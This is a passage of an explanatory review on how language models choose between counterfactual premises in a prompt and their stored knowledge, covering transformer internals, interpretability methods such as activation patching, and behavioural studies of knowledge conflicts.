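# How language models choose between counterfactual premises and stored knowledge

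## The two sources a language model can answer from

A language model is a neural network that answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It can draw on two sources, the knowledge stored in its weights during training and the information in the prompt. Usually both support the same answer, but they can disagree when a prompt deliberately states something false. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) includes this example: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

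To reach the right answer, Italy, the model must override one fact it learned, that Paris is in France, and retrieve another, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because the prompt does not include the tower's location. Yamin and colleagues call these demands contextual override and selective retrieval. The model answers France if it disregards the premise that Paris is in Italy, and it cannot connect the tower to Italy if it discards everything it learned about Paris.

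A model can answer this question correctly without doing both, because "Italy" is the only country in the prompt and the model could simply repeat it. Yamin and colleagues therefore add questions with an irrelevant premise, such as "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The correct answer is still France, but a model that repeats the country in the prompt would answer Canada.

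### Terms

*Stored knowledge* is what a model can recall from its trained weights. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge, memory or prior knowledge. The *context* is the text that the prompt supplies alongside the question. In a *knowledge conflict*, the context and stored knowledge support different answers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) write a(q, c) for the answer to question q that follows from context c, and a(q, ε) for the answer when the context is empty. If the context is "The capital of France is London" and the question asks for the capital of France, then a(q, c) is London, the *context answer*, and a(q, ε) is Paris, the *stored answer*.

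A *counterfactual premise* is a statement or rule in the prompt that contradicts the model's stored knowledge and that a user asks the model to accept for the task. On the disputed point, the model should therefore follow the prompt. Some knowledge conflicts don't involve a counterfactual premise. For example, a user who asks for criticisms of an opinion article containing a misleading claim wants the model to draw on what it already knows.

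*Override* means that a model gives the answer from the context even though it has a different answer stored, so a study of override needs to check for the stored answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept only facts that the model completed correctly when no premise came first. Otherwise, a model that gives the context answer may have had no stored answer to override.

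### Copying, changed rules and inference

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three tasks that make quite different demands.

In the simplest case, the model can answer from the context by copying a false answer stated there. Ortu and colleagues give the model the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and look at the next word it predicts. The context answer, Google, already appears in the prompt after the same words the model has to continue, so the model can give that answer without inferring anything from the premise.

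When a prompt changes a rule, the model has to compute the answer. Suppose a prompt defines the plus sign to return the ordinary sum plus one, and the question is 3 + 3. The answer, 7, appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's memory of arithmetic. Ordinary addition is still useful, because the model can compute 6 first and then add 1. A prompt can also convey the rule through examples alone, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5.

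The Eiffel Tower question belongs to the third task, inferring something new from a false premise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) says the model must depart from the facts, reason under the hypothetical change and carry its consequences through. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides the difficulty into recognizing that the premise has changed and then reasoning coherently within the changed situation.

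How hard it is to recognize that a premise matters depends on where it enters the chain of facts. In the question "What language would people speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain?", the premise replaces the first link, from Paris to its country, and the shared word "Paris" makes its relevance immediately clear. In the Eiffel Tower question, the premise replaces the second link, so the model has to get from the tower to Paris before the premise becomes relevant. Yamin and colleagues consider this case harder. They found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o, often failed when a premise contradicted stored knowledge.

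These differences limit what any single experiment can establish. A component that helps a model repeat "Google" may not help at all with the inference about the tower, where the model can't copy the answer from an earlier sentence in the prompt.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total at a position is its *residual stream*. In symbols:

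$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here x^l is the residual stream after layer l, a^l is the sum of what that layer's attention heads add, and m^l is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, combines their contents in those proportions, transforms the result and adds it to the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that one part of the head's parameters determines where it attends and another determines what it carries over. The *MLP* works on each position separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) summarises the usual division of labour, in which heads route information between positions while MLPs combine features and recall facts.

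At each token, the model can attend only to that token and earlier ones. In the Eiffel Tower question, "Italy" comes after "Paris", so the model's computation at "Paris" cannot reflect the premise. The premise can override stored knowledge only at later positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to produce a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. To follow a knowledge conflict, researchers usually compare two logits, those of the context answer and the stored answer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, they can also split a final logit into approximate contributions from single heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers), while Pythia-6.9B has 1,024.

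### How a stored fact reaches the answer

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

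Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream, whether or not the question asks for them. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector for "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To find the source of these attributes, Geva and colleagues set the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject position. Removing early MLP outputs cut the share of subject-related words among the vector's top 50 tokens by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

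Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the requested attribute from the many at the subject position and carry it to the last position. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token. At the subject position, that token had ranked only about 1,000th on average.

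*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) later gave a more complicated account, in which recall is the sum of several partial contributions. Some attention heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes, even those irrelevant to the question. Others attend to the relation and boost a whole class of possible answers, such as every sport after "plays the sport of", without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also boost the whole class. The correct token scores highest because several of these contributions add to its score.

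The role of the early MLPs also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the early-MLP pattern for GPT and Llama. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. The evidence for this is less consistent than for GPT, because replacing the outputs of those attention layers with corrupted ones barely reduced the measured effect. The difference reappeared only when Choe and colleagues blocked the outputs entirely.

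### How attention heads copy from the prompt

The best-known mechanism for answering from the prompt is the *induction head*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by its behaviour on random sequences of tokens. If a token A came before a token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the head raises the logit of B:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

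An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. When the current token is A, the induction head in the later layer can then find the position that follows the earlier A and copy the token there, B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the head can repeat a false statement as easily as a true one.

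The iPhone prompt fits this pattern because its second "iPhone was developed by" repeats the first. An induction head can attend to the word that followed the phrase the first time, "Google", and make the model more likely to predict it again. The Eiffel Tower question has no such repetition, so literal induction has nothing to copy.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones, and that these heads account for most of what models learn from their prompts. They call their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a series of examples demonstrates, though the two kinds are correlated.

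In research on knowledge conflicts, a *context head* is an attention head said to promote the context answer, and a *memory head* is one said to promote the stored answer, although some heads change roles from one prompt to another.

### The measuring tools

Of the four techniques that recur in this research, one only reads the model's internal states and the other three change them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using readings that take little compute to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

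The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It can show which tokens already score highest at that layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues that uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third when applied to the layer-20 state at "Tower". The lens can mislead because intermediate layers may hold information in a form that the output step cannot decode, and because later layers may overwrite what it shows.

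The risk is greatest in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a corrected version of the lens, with a trained translation step for each layer, and found that the top candidates in early layers were mostly very common tokens. The lens can also miss information at any layer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to push its answer one way, on 12 tasks and six models. He did this by adding a vector to the residual stream. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens almost never had the correct token among its top ten at any layer (the cut-off for both measures was 10% accuracy). A more flexible trained decoder recovered the answer in five of those ten. So when an answer doesn't appear in the lens, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't computed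 it.

*Activation patching* runs the model on two nearly identical prompts and copies an internal activation from one run into the other. For example, copying the right activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Rome to Paris. Patching can show that an activation carries the information that separates the two prompts, but what it proves depends on the direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring an intact activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether it is necessary, and a component can pass only one of these tests.

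Patching can mislead when the altered state produces the expected answer through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four models and found that intervention methods searching for an effective direction readily used them. The problem was rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a search that excluded the main directions in the residual stream still found interventions that worked on a grammar task, and about 30% of these successes depended on unusual downstream activity.

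*Ablation* removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. It can show whether a behaviour depends on that component, but the rest of the network may compensate, making an important component look dispensable. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this in factual recall, where removing one attention layer led another to compensate for part of its effect. Some of the compensation occurs because the model rescales its residual stream before the output step. When removing a head leaves the vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this alone can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value also matters, because the choice of ablation changes which components appear responsible (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026).

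*Scaling* multiplies an activation or an attention weight by a factor α. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, and values above 1 amplify. Ortu and colleagues scale only the attention weight that links a given position to one earlier token, and leave the others unchanged. Scaling can show whether more of a component yields more of a particular answer. Large factors can mislead because they put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) cites experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. If an answer flips at that strength, the component can control the output, but the unmodified model may never use it that way.

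## What models answer when the prompt contradicts what they know

The most direct way to study a knowledge conflict is to give a model a false statement, ask a question that depends on it and record the answer. These behavioural tests don't require access to the model's activations, so researchers can run them even on commercial models whose weights are secret. Models follow the prompt in some tests and stored knowledge in others, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the prompt and the type of task.

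### Questions about a single fact

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3). They took their basic prompt from a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The context answer is London and the stored answer is Warsaw. They let each model write up to ten tokens and checked which of the two cities appeared. They made 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries. Five other relations, such as the author of a book or the sport of an athlete, supplied 193 to 532 prompts each.

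The models gave the stored answer 24% of the time, averaged over the six relations. Larger models tended to give it more often. The Spearman correlation between model size and the share of stored answers was 0.53, where 0 means no trend and 1 means the share rises with every increase in size.

| Relation | Stored answers, average | Correlation with model size | Change after Qwen3 post-training | Change after Ministral-3 Instruct post-training |
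|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 | −10.0 points | +41.4 points |
| Sport of an athlete | 22% | 0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% | 0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 |
| Founder of a company | 7% | 0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 |
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 |
| All six | 24% | 0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 |

A small model may give few stored answers because it has few facts stored. To check this, Fouilhé and colleagues also tested each relation without a false statement, using unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Poland is". Pythia's overall recall rose from 13% in the smallest model to 53% in the largest. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any author in the book set, so they had no stored answer to override when they repeated a false author from the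 prompt.

Capitals and official languages give a fairer test, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them. The correlation with size is weaker for these two relations than for the other four. Larger models know more authors and founders, which probably explains part of the stronger correlations for those relations. The control measures recall for a whole relation, so it does not remove individual facts that a model never knew.

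Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, did filter fact by fact. They asked two yes-or-no questions about each fact, for example whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and kept the fact only if the model answered both correctly when no false statement came first. They then added the false statement and asked both questions again. Their measure, the context-following rate, leaves out inconsistent answers:

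$$\text{CFR} = \frac{C}{C + M}$$

C is the number of facts on which both answers agree with the prompt, and M is the number on which both agree with stored knowledge. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the prompt at a lower rate, so the effect of size remains under the stricter filter. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed the prompt at a high rate at every size.

How often a fact appears in training data also affects which answer a model gives. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated this frequency from how often each country's name appears in general text. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the stored answer clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries than for rarely mentioned ones. Pythia-12B gave the stored capital in 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth.

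The trend disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have learned even rare facts firmly because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, or that their word counts do not match Qwen3's training data. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that, with this prompt, it gave the stored capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency band, which leaves almost no room for a trend.

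Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, had opposite effects in different models. On average, it lowered the share of stored answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. The effect also differed widely between model sizes. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B.

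Du and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally followed the prompt less than their base versions did. The main exception was again Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed the prompt 18.1 points more. Both studies are evidence against a general rule that instruction tuning makes models more, or less, faithful to the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also tested every model on plain text, without the chat format that assistants normally receive, and their ten-token limit kept reasoning models from reasoning before they answered.

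### How wording and surrounding text change the answer

Rewording only the question can reverse a model's behaviour. After the statement that Poland's capital is London, Qwen3-14B never favoured the stored capital when the prompt continued in question-and-answer form, but did so in 95% of cases when it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The abstract of *Memory vs. Context?* gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, while the body gives 95, from this comparison. GPT-2 models varied by at most 16.4 points. For most newer models, an override rate measured with one template is a poor guide to how the same model will behave with another.

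Negating the premise tests whether a context answer reflects acceptance of it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives a reader no reason to answer London. The smallest Pythia model favoured the false city in 96% of the original prompts and 97% of the negated ones, while Pythia-12B's rate fell from 51% to 9%. The small model's result is what we would expect if it copied the city regardless of what the sentence claims, so its high rate of context answers is poor evidence that it accepts premises.

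Repetition also has a strong effect. Stating the falsehood twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers.

Fouilhé and colleagues next replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The share of answers that followed the context rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 medium, already at 94%, gained one point.

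Irrelevant text sometimes had an effect similar to that of the coherent passage, so the passage may not work by making the claim more convincing. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of context answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the rate, as in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, where it fell by 38.8 points. Extra length alone therefore cannot explain why the coherent passage worked in every model. Part of the passage's effect may come from repeating the false answer, since repetition alone worked so well.

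In Pythia-2.8B, moving the false statement from before the filler to after it, directly before the question, cut context answers from 92.5% to 40.7%. If copying depended mainly on how recently the false answer appeared, this move should have increased them. Fouilhé and colleagues consider the result hard to reconcile with a simple account based on induction heads.

Du and colleagues varied the false statement instead of the question, writing each of 3,462 falsehoods in 19 ways that differed in grammatical form, stated source, certainty and tone. Across the 16 models they analysed, the most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and sentences addressed to a child. Weakly worded claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive than a random ordering of the wordings would predict.

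Suppositions, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", were among the more persuasive wordings. Counterfactual conditionals, such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France", were among the least. That conditional doesn't state that London is the capital or present it as an assumption, so Paris is still the correct answer, and the low ranking need not mean that models resist counterfactuals. The same is true of "My brother believes the capital of France is London". The ranking therefore reflects both how persuasive a wording is and how far it commits the reader to the claim.

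### How the task changes the effect of a conflict

Most of these tests count the answer given in the context as correct. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts constant and varied the task. They first recorded each model's answers to questions, keeping only those it gave consistently across different phrasings. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In their example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder. The plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and the absurd one to a dance party.

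The contradiction made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But accuracy fell in all six models tested when they had to answer a question from the passage, with instructions to ignore their own beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it knew.

Sun and colleagues then reversed the task, asking the model to answer from its own knowledge and supplying the passage only as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. A fixed preference for either source could not explain why the model sometimes wrongly relied on stored knowledge in the earlier task and on the passage in this one. The facts came from collections of questions with more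 than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer after reading a plausible passage may have been responding sensibly to evidence.

In their experiments, adding an explanation to a plausible passage made models follow it more. Repeating the passage to reach the same length helped at least as much on tasks that required using the passage, and hurt performance less on tasks that required stored knowledge.

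The same conflict can distort the grading. Many tests use a second language model to decide whether an answer is correct, and this grader has its own stored knowledge. In one example, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the expected answer was yes. The model under test answered yes and repeated the passage's false advice about sandpaper and motor oil. The grader, GPT-4o, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A grader with this bias will undercount answers that follow the context, so Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for their main results.

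### Deductions with every premise in the prompt

Researchers who test whether models can reason from a false premise, rather than only repeat it, often start with problems that supply every fact the model needs.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced one such test, PrOntoQA. Each problem describes a small ontology (a hierarchy of categories and their properties) and asks whether a statement about an individual is true. For example, the prompt states that each cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat. The model has to write out the steps and decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true.

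The ontologies come in three kinds:

- True ontologies use real categories in their real relations, such as cats and carnivores.
- False ontologies use real categories in random relations, so a prompt might state that all mammals are cats.
- Fictional ontologies use invented words, such as "wumpus".

Invented words remove the conflict because the model has no stored knowledge about wumpuses that could contradict the prompt. The model also cannot recall the conclusion, so it has to derive it. The fictional problems can therefore serve as a baseline. A score above this baseline on true ontologies suggests that stored knowledge helps, and a score below it on false ones suggests that contradicting stored knowledge hurts.

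Of the models Saparov and He tested, only text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, performed better than chance. Compared with fictional ontologies, which use invented words, it did much better on true ones and only slightly worse on false ones. Most of the gap between true and false problems therefore came from true facts helping the model. It could use what it knew to skip steps, and its score on true ontologies did not fall when the proof grew from three steps to five. On the longest fictional problems, 93.2% of its individual steps were valid. Its failures usually began with a valid step that led away from the conclusion. Earlier in 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues had also found that fictional and counterfactual settings impair reasoning, but they did not examine individual steps.

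Fictional problems are an imperfect baseline, because unfamiliar words may be harder for models. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B solved 52.5% of problems with false ontologies and 35.9% of those with fictional ones, on a modified PrOntoQA that required every step to be correct. If unfamiliar words lower accuracy on the fictional problems, comparing the two types will understate how much a contradiction lowers accuracy.

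*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) presents CounterLogic, a test that places real categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, rather than invented words in nine forms of argument. Half of the arguments are valid, and among both the valid and the invalid ones, half of the conclusions are true in reality. A model that relies only on the logic should do equally well on true and false conclusions.

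Across CounterLogic and five other datasets, 11 models averaged 72% accuracy when the problem agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, despite instructions to disregard factual correctness. The CounterLogic comparison covers valid arguments, so the additional errors there are cases where a model rejected a conclusion that follows from the premises but is false in reality. Psychologists call the same tendency in people belief bias.

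The gap depended heavily on the form of the argument. It was small for the simplest form (A implies B, A is true, so B is true) but exceeded 30 points for arguments by elimination (either A or B is true, A is false, so B is true). Adding intermediate steps barely changed the gap, which suggests that the models' difficulty with false content does not come from losing track of a long chain of reasoning.

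Joishy and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually believable, then posed the logical problem in a separate turn. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both requests in one prompt did not help. They interpret the original errors as a failure to suppress stored knowledge. Since the remedy let models solve some problems they had failed, an inability to perform the deduction cannot explain all the errors. The result does not identify what changed inside the model.

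CRiT-QA, by Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), uses passages of ordinary prose instead of short lists of premises. Its questions require a chain of facts from several documents, such as who founded the company that distributed a certain film. Yun and colleagues kept the questions but used a language model to replace each answer along the chain with an invented one and rewrite the documents to match. They then added documents that support wrong chains with answers of the same type.

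| Documents supplied | Gemini-2.5-Pro, exact answers | Qwen2.5-7B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Rewritten with false facts | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewritten, plus misleading documents | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

For both models, the change of facts lowered scores more than the misleading documents did. In the paper's main results, Gemini-2.5-Pro has a lower score on the full test, 44.3%, but the change of facts would still have the larger effect with that figure.

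The drop from the first row to the second reflects more than conflict. With the original documents, a model can answer some questions from memory without reading. The rewritten facts remove this help and also contradict what the model knows. PrOntoQA's results suggest that losing the help of memory can account for much of such a drop. Yun and colleagues included no condition that separates the two effects.

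### Inferences that also need stored knowledge

PrOntoQA, CounterLogic and CRiT-QA supply all the facts the model needs, so a model can succeed on them without using its stored knowledge. The Eiffel Tower question also requires the model to recall some stored facts and set aside others. Yamin and colleagues tested deployed models on this combination of premise and stored knowledge, using questions about cause and effect. In each question, the model must assume that one event causes another, then answer yes or no to whether a certain event causes a further one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

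One study compared four kinds of premise, using GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

| Relation of the premise to stored knowledge | Sample premise | Sample question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
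| Contradicts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

The models could use a premise that agreed with their stored knowledge and ignore an irrelevant one. They had more trouble combining a new premise with a stored fact, and when the premise contradicted stored knowledge, they did little better than guessing. Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem for GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy makes deployed models less likely to depart from stored knowledge, and they trained small models from scratch to study the difficulty without that influence.

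The strength of the third result depends on the questions, and the sample question has more than one defensible answer. The expected answer is yes, on the reasoning that rain leads to larger deserts and larger deserts lead to more cactuses. But a person can accept the premise and still answer no, because excess water rots the roots of a cactus and the prompt doesn't suspend that fact. Yamin and colleagues describe the premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, yet the prompt only instructs the model to assume that rain expands deserts, and doesn't specify which other effects of rain cease. The premise also conflicts with the meaning of "desert", a place with little rain, so a reader has to decide whether the new, rainy desert would still suit cactuses.

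The Eiffel Tower question has none of these problems. If Paris were in Italy, the tower would still be in Paris, and a place is normally in only one country, so the premise rules out France as the answer. A premise that gives a cause a new effect doesn't necessarily rule out the old ones, because a cause can have many effects.

The same problem could affect other examples, because a language model generated the chains of events. To create a contradiction, Yamin and colleagues prompted it for an event opposite to the normal effect, with "Obesity -> Weight Loss" among the examples, and then asked it to continue from there. The expected answers are based on these chains, so any doubtful link makes them doubtful too. The direct prompt also includes an invitation to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which a model could reasonably take as permission to use other facts about rain.

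Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, which shows that the expected answers in that scenario follow a pattern a model can learn. It raised accuracy only marginally when the premise contradicted stored knowledge, which could mean that overriding that knowledge is difficult or that the expected answers are inconsistent. The test gives good evidence that contradictory premises lower agreement with the intended answer, but accuracy near 50% does not establish that models cannot make the inference. Questions like the Eiffel Tower example, where the premise leaves only one answer, would test this more conclusively.

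### Results on models from 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested more recent models on open-ended reasoning. *The Illusion of What If* posed hypothetical scenarios and scored responses on their causal structure and on how much of the expected answer they covered. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, which fits the idea that stable mechanisms make consequences easier to trace. A low score can reflect missing details as well as interference from stored knowledge, so these figures are not comparable with accuracy on questions that have one right answer.

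*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used altered laws of physics to make the contradiction more precise. In the easiest of its three worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the hardest, Decay World, changes the laws in four domains at once. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times, for 45 attempts in all.

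The clearest finding was that models could handle the direction of an effect differently from its numerical size. This discrepancy did not occur under F = mv, where none of the 45 ratios checked showed leakage from ordinary physics. These models could therefore replace a single equation, even though the replacement contradicts one of the most familiar laws in their training data. With five attempts per combination, there is too little data for precise estimates of how the models behave in general.

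These results suggest that recent large models, at least, can override stored knowledge. They don't show how reliably the same models combine a false premise with facts they must retrieve themselves.

### One wrong answer, several possible causes

A model's answer shows whether the prompt or stored knowledge prevailed, but different processes can produce the same answer. For example, a model that reads that Paris is in Italy could still answer that the Eiffel Tower is in France for more than one reason.

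If a prompt places Paris in another country and the model still answers that the Eiffel Tower is in France, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may have ignored the premise and computed its answer as it would have without it. It may have failed to retrieve the fact that connects the premise to the question, which is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A model that has learned a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and France can answer without using that fact, so the premise doesn't affect its answer. Or the model may have processed the premise correctly but treated it as an error to correct, because its training rewarded factual accuracy.

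Additional questions can help show why a model fails under a counterfactual premise. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks under changed rules, such as addition in base 9, and paired each task with a simpler comprehension check. For base 9, the check asked which number comes after a given one. A model that carries correctly on this check but fails at addition has not simply ignored the instruction to use base 9. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the changed rules than under the normal ones.

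Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code that draws an object upside down or rotated, along with a line that belongs at the top of the upright picture. GPT-4 moved the line to the right place but often left the object, such as a house or a penguin, upright. In those cases, it had processed the instruction but applied it to only part of the picture.

A comprehension check can make the first explanation unlikely, but it can't distinguish between the other two. It also doesn't show that the model used the premise in the main task, since the model may use a different computation for the check. By having models write out their reasoning, Saparov and He could locate the first faulty step. But a written step that repeats the premise doesn't show that the premise influenced the answer.

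Correct answers raise the same difficulty because copying can also produce them. The smallest Pythia model, for example, copies from the prompt even when the word "not" is added. To find out which computation produced an answer, researchers have to examine the model's activations and intervene on them.

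## Which attention heads push toward each answer

The residual stream at the last position of a prompt is a sum of vectors, including one from each attention head, so researchers can work out how much each head adds to any word's final score, or logit. This technique, direct logit attribution, computes the dot product of the head's vector and the word's row in the unembedding matrix. A result of 2 means that the head raises the word's logit by about 2, and −2 means that the head lowers it by about 2.

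In a knowledge conflict, two words matter, so researchers compute both numbers and subtract:

$$\Delta_h = u_{\text{context}} \cdot a_h - u_{\text{stored}} \cdot a_h$$

Here a_h is the vector that head h adds to the residual stream, and the two u's are the unembedding rows for the context answer and the stored answer. The head pushes toward the context answer when Δ_h is positive and toward the stored answer when it is negative. These values are approximate because they leave out the model's rescaling of the residual stream before the output step. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also leaves out this rescaling when it splits a logit into parts.

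Researchers can also split a head's contribution by the position it comes from. This separates where a head reads (its attention weights) from what it writes (the vector it adds). *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which attention weights alone would point to the wrong head. Two heads both read "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is a person called Yuki. One gives the tower 30% of its attention but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other gives it 8% and adds 1.3 points.

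### A memory head for world capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used attribution to look for heads that determine which of the two answers the model gives. Their 62,992 prompts stated false capitals, in the format that Fouilhé and colleagues later reused.

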